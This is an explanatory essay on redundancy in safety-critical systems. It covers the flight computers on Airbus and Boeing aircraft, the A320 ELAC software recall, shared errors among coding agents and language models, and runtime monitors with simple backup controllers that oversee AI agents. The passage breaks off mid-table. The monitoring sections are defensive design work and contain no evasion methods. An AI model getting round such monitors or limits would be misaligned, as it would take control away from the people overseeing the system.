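Each flight-control computer on Airbus aircraft is effectively two computers side by side. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes a command channel that moves the control surfaces and a monitoring channel, running different software, that checks it. If their results diverge significantly, relays disconnect the whole computer from the aircraft, without any attempt to identify which channel was right. Another computer, already running as a hot standby, takes over almost at once. Airbus keeps its standbys powered so that dormant faults can be detected, and it prefers continuous monitoring to periodic maintenance tests, though oversensitive monitoring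 burdens airlines with alerts.

Four such computers can control pitch, the raising and lowering of the nose, on the A340-600, and any one of them is enough. Three would have met the safety objectives, but the fourth lets the aircraft take off with one already broken.

The computers also come in two designs, which on the A320 are the ELAC (elevator and aileron computer) and the SEC (spoiler and elevator computer). The SEC has simpler software with fewer functions. This difference proved useful on one A320 flight. The air conditioning failed, and both ELACs were lost in the heat because a batch of them contained a component with the wrong temperature range.

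The Boeing 777 uses voting instead. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes that calculate the same control laws at the same time. Two lanes in a computer can declare the third faulty. Each computer also compares its own command with those of the other two and sends on the middle value, so the system does not depend on a single voter.

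Taking the middle value suits sensor readings that are never exactly equal. If three radio altimeters read 198, 201 and 500 feet, the middle value is 201, while the average would be a dangerous figure of about 300. Once one altimeter has failed, the 777's computers can't tell which of the remaining two is wrong, so they discard both if the readings differ by more than a set amount.

That amount is hard to choose, because too small a threshold rejects healthy channels and too large a one lets errors through. For the Space Shuttle, NASA initially planned to simply compare the data, discard outliers and take the middle value, but managing redundancy "proved to be extremely complex and troublesome".

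### The A320 recall of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident investigations. France's investigators, the BEA, found that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Their preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says it probably happened during a switchover between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), when the standby was supposed to help.

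Four weeks later Airbus, in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), told airlines that one version of the ELAC hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return both ELACs to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) put the number of affected jets at about 6,000. The FAA, in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft under its order might need the work, which took three hours per aircraft.

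Redundancy is the standard defence against radiation that flips a bit in a computer's memory. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a particle strikes only one channel, and the others outvote it. Software can add protection inside a channel. Daniels helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the others.

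It is not publicly known how a bad command got through on the JetBlue flight. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced functions that the other channels did not cross-check. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the European regulator's current order, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 but allows other approved versions besides L103+.

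Even so, the recall shows how an update can give redundant computers the same weakness. The particle strikes were random, but every computer of that type with L104 was vulnerable to them. The weakness came in an update that Airbus labelled as supporting "Safety Beyond Standard", and installing it on both ELACs left neither with the older software. Similarly, when a supplier updates a model that three redundant agents share, none of them still runs the older version. Airlines could go back to a version with a long record, but a company that rents its model may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old one.

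### Voting on text and plans

Voting works only when correct channels give the same or nearly the same output, as two altimeters should. Two language models drafting a letter to the same customer will almost never produce the same text, even if both letters are acceptable.

A voter that compares answers word for word counts a correct but different answer as a fault, which can make voting less reliable than a single model. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time, independently. If the question has one right answer, two-out-of-three voting returns it 97.2% of the time. If there are two equally good answers, which the models choose equally often, at least two models give the same right answer only 85% of the time. With ten equally good answers, the figure falls to 23%.

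One remedy is to vote only on the parts of the output that have a single correct form. For a payment these are the payee, the amount, the currency and the date, and for an insurance claim they include the decision to pay or refuse. This works well for those fields but leaves the rest unchecked. Three models could correctly agree to refuse a claim while the refusal letter gives an unlawful reason.

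Another option is to have a further language model judge whether the answers mean the same thing. That model is then the voter, so the earlier formula applies to it. If each channel has a reliability of 0.9, the voter has to be right more than 92.6% of the time for voting to be more reliable than using a single channel. The voter is also about as complicated as the channels it compares, so relying on a single voter can't be justified by its simplicity, as it usually is.

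Plans are harder still to vote on, because they cannot be averaged. If one driving model would pass an obstacle on the left, another would pass it on the right, and a third would brake in its lane, the middle steering command points straight at the obstacle. Combining that command with the speed from either of the first two plans would cause a crash, though all three plans were safe. Likewise, if one software agent plans to refund a customer's card and another plans to issue a voucher, a system that switches between them halfway may do both. The voter has to pick one complete plan, and a standby that takes over needs a record of which steps the first agent has finished.

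It seems more promising to let one model propose a plan and have the others vote only on whether to allow it. This turns an open-ended question back into a choice between two actions, so the table of payment checks applies. However, the models become somewhat less independent, since a reviewer that reads a plausible plan may accept an error it would not have made itself.

Aviation has not settled the question of voting either. *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, a set of slides (Traverse, May 2026), sketches three roles for AI in the cockpit: an adviser, a "virtual co-pilot" that could land the aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, and a "savior" that invents a solution in an exceptional emergency. Traverse writes "Vote?" beside the co-pilot but does not mention voting for the savior, whose solutions would be the hardest to compare.

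## Why redundant AI systems fail together

The gains calculated so far for spare channels and voting assume that channels fail independently, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This is roughly true of valves that wear out. Researchers tested the assumption on computer programs in the 1980s and found it false, and several groups have since found the same for language models. They still disagree about how much of the benefit of redundancy remains.

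### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when several channels fail for the same reason. On the A320 whose air conditioning had broken down, heat caused both elevator aileron computers (ELACs) to fail. Two AI models that check the same payment may both fail because they share a supplier, rely on the same misleading document or have the same gap in their training data.

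Engineers often describe this risk with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a channel's failures that strike the other channels as well. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 1% and β = 10%, which are roughly the figures for the paired shutoff valves, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 900. It would be one in 10,000 if the failures were independent.

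Adding a third channel barely helps, because the chance that all channels fail cannot drop below βp, which is one in 1,000 here, however many channels there are. Halving β would cut the chance that two channels both fail to about one in 1,700, so money can be better spent on making two channels more different than on buying a third.

Engineers can estimate the beta factor for valves from long service records, but AI models lack such records. The beta factor also treats shared failures as equally likely at any moment, whereas a model's mistakes depend on its input.

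### Hard inputs are hard for every channel

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. If a developer picks two of these programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use,

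P(one fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that two programs both fail, assuming their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The failures of very reliable programs can therefore still be far from independent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of invoices are so badly scanned that each of two channels misreads them half the time, and that neither channel misreads the rest. Each channel then fails on 0.5% of invoices. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one invoice in 40,000. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5², or one in 400, which is 100 times as often.

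Majority voting does not reduce failures in this example. The voting formula predicts that three channels, each with a 0.5% failure rate, will produce a wrong majority about once in 13,000 invoices. But on a bad scan, each channel is right only half the time, and so is the majority. The system therefore still fails on one invoice in 200, the same rate as a single channel, and adding more channels would not lower it.

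In their own, less extreme example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, that a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest inputs, and that the average failure rate is two in 10,000. A developer would then need 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed in deliberately different ways, often called forced diversity. Methods A and B then each have their own pattern of difficulty:

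P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be negative. If method A fails only on bad scans and method B only on foreign currencies, and no invoice has both problems, the two never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Methods that differ this much are hard to find in practice. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) concludes that changing the AI model, the software around it and the programming language is not enough.

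### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Its advocates in the 1980s argued that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's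 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, including one from Virginia and one from California that did so 325 times.

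Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, but they did not claim that it is useless. They advised against relying on it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

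Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then handled a million cases correctly.

The other programs' failures overlapped heavily. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the programming language did not help much either. There were 419 cases on which at least two Python programs failed, and the number was the same for Rust and for Pascal. The repeated number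 suggests that a single block of cases accounted for nearly all the shared failures.

Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped on average. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, majority voting averaged 131 failures per million, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate the benefit of voting because one program failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, and the published figures imply that voting among them would have cut failures by between a fifth and a third. Voting reliably removed mistakes that only the bad program made, but not mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

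### Where the shared faults came from

The agents' most common mistake was in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be smaller. If the points lie nearly in a line, for example, the circle through all three is very large, but a circle as wide as the distance between the two outermost points is enough to contain them.

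The other shared fault that Ron and colleagues describe in detail involved a specification that did not make clear which of two angles to compare with a threshold. Either choice gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison of limited precision, and the answers differed in borderline cases.

The students had made errors of the same kind. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless unless precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, not only when it is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

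Ron and colleagues blame most of the agents' errors on weaknesses in the specification, which seems to understate the agents' own mistakes. The question about the circle was clear, and the programs solved a different problem. Knight and Leveson, who had revised a specification already used by another team, thought that none of the students' shared faults came from it. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation fits both sets of results better, because some parts of the problem are harder than others for both students and agents.

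The same mistake can cause different failures. The cosine error made individual student programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two of them fail together on only eight cases. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) inspected 34 partly correct solutions to one programming problem. The solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it.

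### Language models choose the same wrong answers

AI models that read documents or make decisions can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

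Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Buying models from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

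Similar errors can also harm people when the models belong to separate organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of the gap is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere, but a person whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of a fair reading elsewhere than if the models' errors were independent.

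### Nine judges, about two votes

When several models vote, a useful way to express the overlap is the effective number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the panel above 1/0.391, or 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions.

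All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is useful but far below the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

These figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. However, in a separate test where the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was about 93% accurate but still worth only two votes.

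### A ceiling that no vote can pass

A large panel of models fails on the cases that every member gets wrong, and correlations between pairs of models don't determine how many such cases there are. Suppose three models each fail on half of a set of questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter of the set, as independence predicts. With these same pairwise figures, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

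*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often all the models in a group answer the same question wrongly. If this happens on 5% of questions, no system that picks one of the models' answers can be more than 95% accurate, whether it takes a vote or sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models' errors predicted about 2%.

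The 5.2% comes from only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When 67 models all miss the same mathematics problem, a mistake in the answer key or the automatic marking is also an obvious possible explanation. The ceiling follows from logic and does not depend on these numbers, but it does not apply to a system that can decline to answer or look something up.

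Most voting systems are much less accurate than they would be if they chose the right answer whenever at least one model gave it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document that the models had not received.

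### Is diversity oversold?

The case against diversity is that one good model usually does as well as several models voting together, and costs much less. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and found that majority votes of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. No combination of models beat the best single one. In the missile experiment, every program written with Codex that passed the entry tests got all one million cases right, so choosing a better programmer would have worked better than voting.

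The case for diversity is that people often do not know which model is best. The table compares a majority vote with the average single channel and the best one. The averages in its first two rows are calculated from the individual models' published scores.

| Test | Average single channel | Majority vote | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | 74.6% right | 84.3% | 90.5% |
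| Sentence comparison, nine models (Kohli) | 67.5% right | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Programming problems, votes of five (Nogueira and colleagues) | 88% reliable | 91% | 98% |
| Missile program, votes of three (Ron and colleagues) | 387 failures per million | 131 | 0 |

Voting beat the average model in every row, but it never clearly beat the best one. The two camps mostly differ in which of these they compare voting with. An operator with a good test set should use it to find the best model, then use that model. Voting gives some protection against picking a bad model when there is no good test set or the work changes faster than the tests. But if weak models get an equal vote, the result can fall well short of the best model's, as the Colombian result shows.

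Accuracy is also the wrong measure if the second channel is there to raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Such a system can work without identifying which program is right, and it becomes dangerous only when both make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined pairs drawn from 15 models, using each model's internal activity to judge whether statements were true. Disagreement exposed roughly 40% of the false statements that the more accurate model in a pair had accepted. A safeguard with that detection rate is worth having, but it would justify only a small credit in a safety calculation.

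On balance, diversity is oversold as a way to reach very low failure rates, but it is worthwhile as an easy source of alarms. It is unclear whether better models will change this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, while in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the other models. These findings could both be right, because Kim's group measured whether models chose the same wrong option and Nogueira's measured whether they failed the same test.

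### What makes channels fail less alike

Giving each channel different information should help most, because two channels that read the same invoice are exposed to the same smudges and forgeries. A check that looks up the supplier's bank account in a separately maintained register can catch a forged account number that would get past any number of models reading the invoice. This works only if the register is separate from the invoices. If an agent updates it from incoming invoices, the forgery reaches both channels.

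A different method helps if it is different enough. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, votes among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement possible under independence, compared with 44% when at least two models were involved. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 37% to 44%, and mixing styles of prompt only from 41% to 44%. Giving one model three personas is therefore a poor substitute for using three models. Recalculating an invoice total with ordinary arithmetic is a bigger change of method than either. (A human reviewer also works differently, though people may still miss the errors that a model makes.)

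The second channel must also be good at the job. Gorbett and colleagues split the rate at which two models are both wrong into their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation r between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Replacing a model with one whose errors are less correlated can make joint failures more common if the new model errs more often. In a hypothetical example, two models that each err 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, are both wrong in 2.15% of cases. Replacing one with a model that has a correlation of only 0.2 but errs 15% of the time raises the figure to 2.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models, but reduced the rate at which both accepted a false statement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another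 method, the rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to choose a pair by testing it than by which companies made the models.

A clearer specification removes errors caused by ambiguity. If a benefits rule says "resident for six months" without saying whether absences count, several models may apply the same unlawful interpretation. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which two independent specifications were compared before anyone wrote the programs, which exposed faults in the specifications. In a simpler version for AI agents, each agent could write down its interpretation of the rule and a person could resolve any differences, though this would not reveal a misreading that all the agents share.

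Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, but that an aircraft still crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers can do the same for AI channels by listing everything the channels share, such as the base model, documents, prompts, tools and cloud provider, and asking what would happen if each were wrong.

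### How to measure shared failure

The basic measurement is simple. Run every channel on the same T cases with known answers, and count how many cases each gets wrong and how many they get wrong together. If two channels fail F₁ and F₂ times, the number of joint failures expected under independence is

F₁F₂/T

Suppose two models check the same 10,000 old invoices, and one misreads 200 and the other 150. If their errors were independent, both models would be expected to misread the same invoice in three cases. If this happens in 60 cases, a safety case that assumes independence underestimates joint failures by a factor of 20. The measured joint failure rate, 0.6%, is the useful result because it already includes the effect of any causes of error the models share.

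A count of joint failures should separate cases where the models give the same wrong answer from cases where they give different wrong answers. If one model reads a $500 invoice as $5,000 and another reads it as $50, both are wrong, but comparing their outputs reveals the problem. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "reject", two models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing their outputs can't reveal the error.

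An operator should count shared failures separately for difficult cases. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted inputs. A sample of routine work may contain too few difficult cases to show this overlap. The operator can add more, as long as the final estimate weights them by how often they occur in use. With three or more channels, the operator should also count the cases on which a majority fails and those on which all fail, since neither can be calculated from the pairwise figures.

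Correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking models about a statement and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Without using the correct answers, the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a low result is not evidence that they fail independently.

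## Runtime monitors with a simpler backup controller

Adding more AI models to a system gives limited protection because the models tend to fail on the same hard cases. An alternative is to let a complex controller that nobody has proved safe do the normal work while a separate, much simpler runtime monitor checks its actions or their effects. When the monitor detects a problem, it hands control to a backup controller that is also simple and well tested. This can work because the monitor only has to check actions, which is often easier than choosing good ones, and the backup only has to keep the system safe, which is often easier than doing the job well.

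Sorting is a small example. A program that sorts a long list quickly can be intricate enough to hide bugs, but it is easy to write a short check that the output is in order and no items are missing. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the original list instead. The result is always right and usually fast. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach as using simplicity to control complexity. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, gives the paper's main conclusion that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on whether a simple, reliable core protects the critical functions.

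### Switching while the backup can still cope

Unlike a backup sorting program, which can start again from the original list, a backup controller in a moving vehicle has to start from whatever speed and position the main controller has left it with. The monitor must therefore intervene while the backup still has time to act. The usual solution is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 proposal. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to controllers that use deep learning. The design has four steps.

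1. List the states that the system must never enter, such as contact with an obstacle. All other states are admissible.
2. Find the safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system admissible from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so its state is admissible, but it cannot stop in time and is therefore outside the safe set.
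3. Draw the switching boundary inside the safe set, leaving enough margin for the backup to take effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which bases the margin on how fast the system's state can change and how long one control step lasts.
4. Decide when the main controller gets control back.

The second step is usually the hardest. Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, which makes the check quick during operation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complicated systems the calculation may be intractable or may exclude many safe states. The monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but a longer forecast is more sensitive to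 errors in the data.

The proof of safety depends on the vehicle's physics, the monitor and the backup, not on how the main controller chooses its commands. A company can therefore replace the AI model without repeating the proof, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This avoids much of the trouble with test evidence, which becomes invalid each time the model is updated.

A monitor does not make every model acceptable. In a hypothetical case where an AI pilot endangers an aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours and the target is one catastrophe per billion hours, the monitor and backup together may fail on only one demand in a million. That is a tenth of the lowest failure probability in the highest safety integrity level. Hobbs and colleagues also say that some confidence in the main controller itself is still necessary.

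### A vehicle that must brake before an obstacle

Suppose that an AI model is driving a vehicle towards a stationary obstacle and that the backup can only brake, at a rate a. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) From speed v, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the safe set contains every state in which the gap g to the obstacle satisfies

g ≥ v²/(2a)

With a = 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), the vehicle needs 40 m. A monitor that waited until the gap was exactly 40 m would act too late, because the brakes take time to respond. Let τ be the longest possible delay between crossing the boundary and braking, including the interval between the monitor's checks. In the worst case, the model accelerates at its maximum rate p throughout the delay. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the measured gap falls to

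vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2a) + e

where e is the largest error in the distance measurement. The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the third is the braking distance from the higher speed. The table uses τ = 0.5 s, p = 2 m/s² and e = 2 m.

| Speed | Braking distance alone | Gap at which the monitor switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 19 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 56 m |
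| 30 m/s | 90 m | 113 m |

A faster backup lets the AI model keep control for longer. At 20 m/s, halving the delay would give the model another 7 m before the backup has to take over.

The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the model. Suppose the monitor switches at 56 m, but the model did not accelerate during the delay and the distance reading was exact. The vehicle then has room to spare, and once it has slowed to 5.7 m/s, with 9.6 m left, it is back inside the switching boundary. If the monitor returned control at that moment, the model might drive at the obstacle again, and the monitor would have to take over again. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, can wear out machinery and alarm passengers. As the alternative, Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition holds. For this vehicle,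 the condition could be that the path is clear or that a person has found out what went wrong.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) makes this architecture an industry standard. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones with functions that developers cannot assure by the usual checks on the development process, such as those based on machine learning. The standard calls the unproven part the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function."

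During flight, an input manager checks the incoming data, for example by comparing separate measurements with a known model of how the aircraft behaves. The safety monitor then compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both with a trigger threshold. If it crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, and a switch sends only that function's commands to the aircraft. The monitor may return control to the complex function once that function behaves acceptably again.

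The threshold lies inside a second set of limits, the predefined bounds. Crossing the threshold is expected, and the recovery function should handle it, but ASTM treats any crossing of the bounds as a failure of the whole arrangement. In the braking example, the threshold at 20 m/s is a gap of 56 m and the bound is contact with the obstacle.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the group that revised the standard, explain two conditions that the arrangement must meet. First, if the complex function does a job that would normally require the strictest development checks, the monitor, switch and recovery function must pass those checks instead. Second, in all conditions where the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. The designer has to fill any gap or forbid operation in those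 conditions. For example, an AI pilot that could fly in heavy icing would have to avoid it if the backup could not fly in it.

### The fighter that pulls itself up

ASTM also allows the complex function to be a person, as in the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It protects pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because they have fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

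Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, explains that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. As soon as the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it will clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

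In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the recovery and started to pull up too.

The system waits so long because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. Its developers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before the automatic manoeuvre would graze the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. An alert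 pilot would already have pulled up before less time than that remained, so a system that waits until then does not interfere. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

The same priorities leave gaps in its protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

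Auto GCAS has a good record, though sources differ on how many aircraft it has saved. The Air Force said in 2022 that it had saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the system's developers, lists 12 F-16 saves, with 13 pilots aboard. The EurAsian Times reports that Lockheed counts only one of the three F-22 incidents as a save by the software, apparently because the available data and the software versions differed. These counts also don't measure how often the system missed an impending collision.

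Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, reports that in tests before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that puts the failure probability below about one in 560 with 95% confidence, if the test dives resembled real emergencies and were independent of one another. The Navy has since tested a similar system, which warns the pilot before it takes over, for its older F/A-18s. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that 16 of the 64 test flights were devoted to checking for false warnings and needless takeovers.

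### Shutdown systems and trading limits

Process plants have long kept their control and shutdown systems separate. The control system continuously adjusts valves to keep the pressure where the operators want it. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and acts only when the pressure gets too high. If a sensor in the control system sticks at a low reading, the controller may keep raising the pressure, but the shutdown system can still stop the process because it uses its own sensor. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, therefore requires enough separation that the control system cannot compromise the shutdown system. A plant could use an AI model in its control system to save energy while giving the model no access to the shutdown logic.

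The trip point is calculated the same way as the braking distance. Suppose a vessel is safe up to 50 bar, its pressure can rise by at most 0.1 bar per second, and the shutdown system needs 16 seconds to detect the problem and close the valves (these numbers are invented). The pressure can rise by 1.6 bar in that time, and the gauge can be off by up to 0.4 bar, so the system has to trip at 48 bar.

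Brokers use similar monitors to check trading orders. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or let their clients do so. They must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a hedge fund's trading algorithm cannot raise its own limit. The algorithm may be complicated and change every week, but checking whether an order would take the day's total above $10 million requires only addition and a comparison.

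### Rules and models as monitors for AI agents

An agent that pays suppliers can work under the same kind of limits. The table uses invented amounts to compare three safeguards around it.

| Safeguard | Example | How to establish that it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent's bank login can pay only approved accounts | Inspect the bank's settings | A wrong payment to an approved account |
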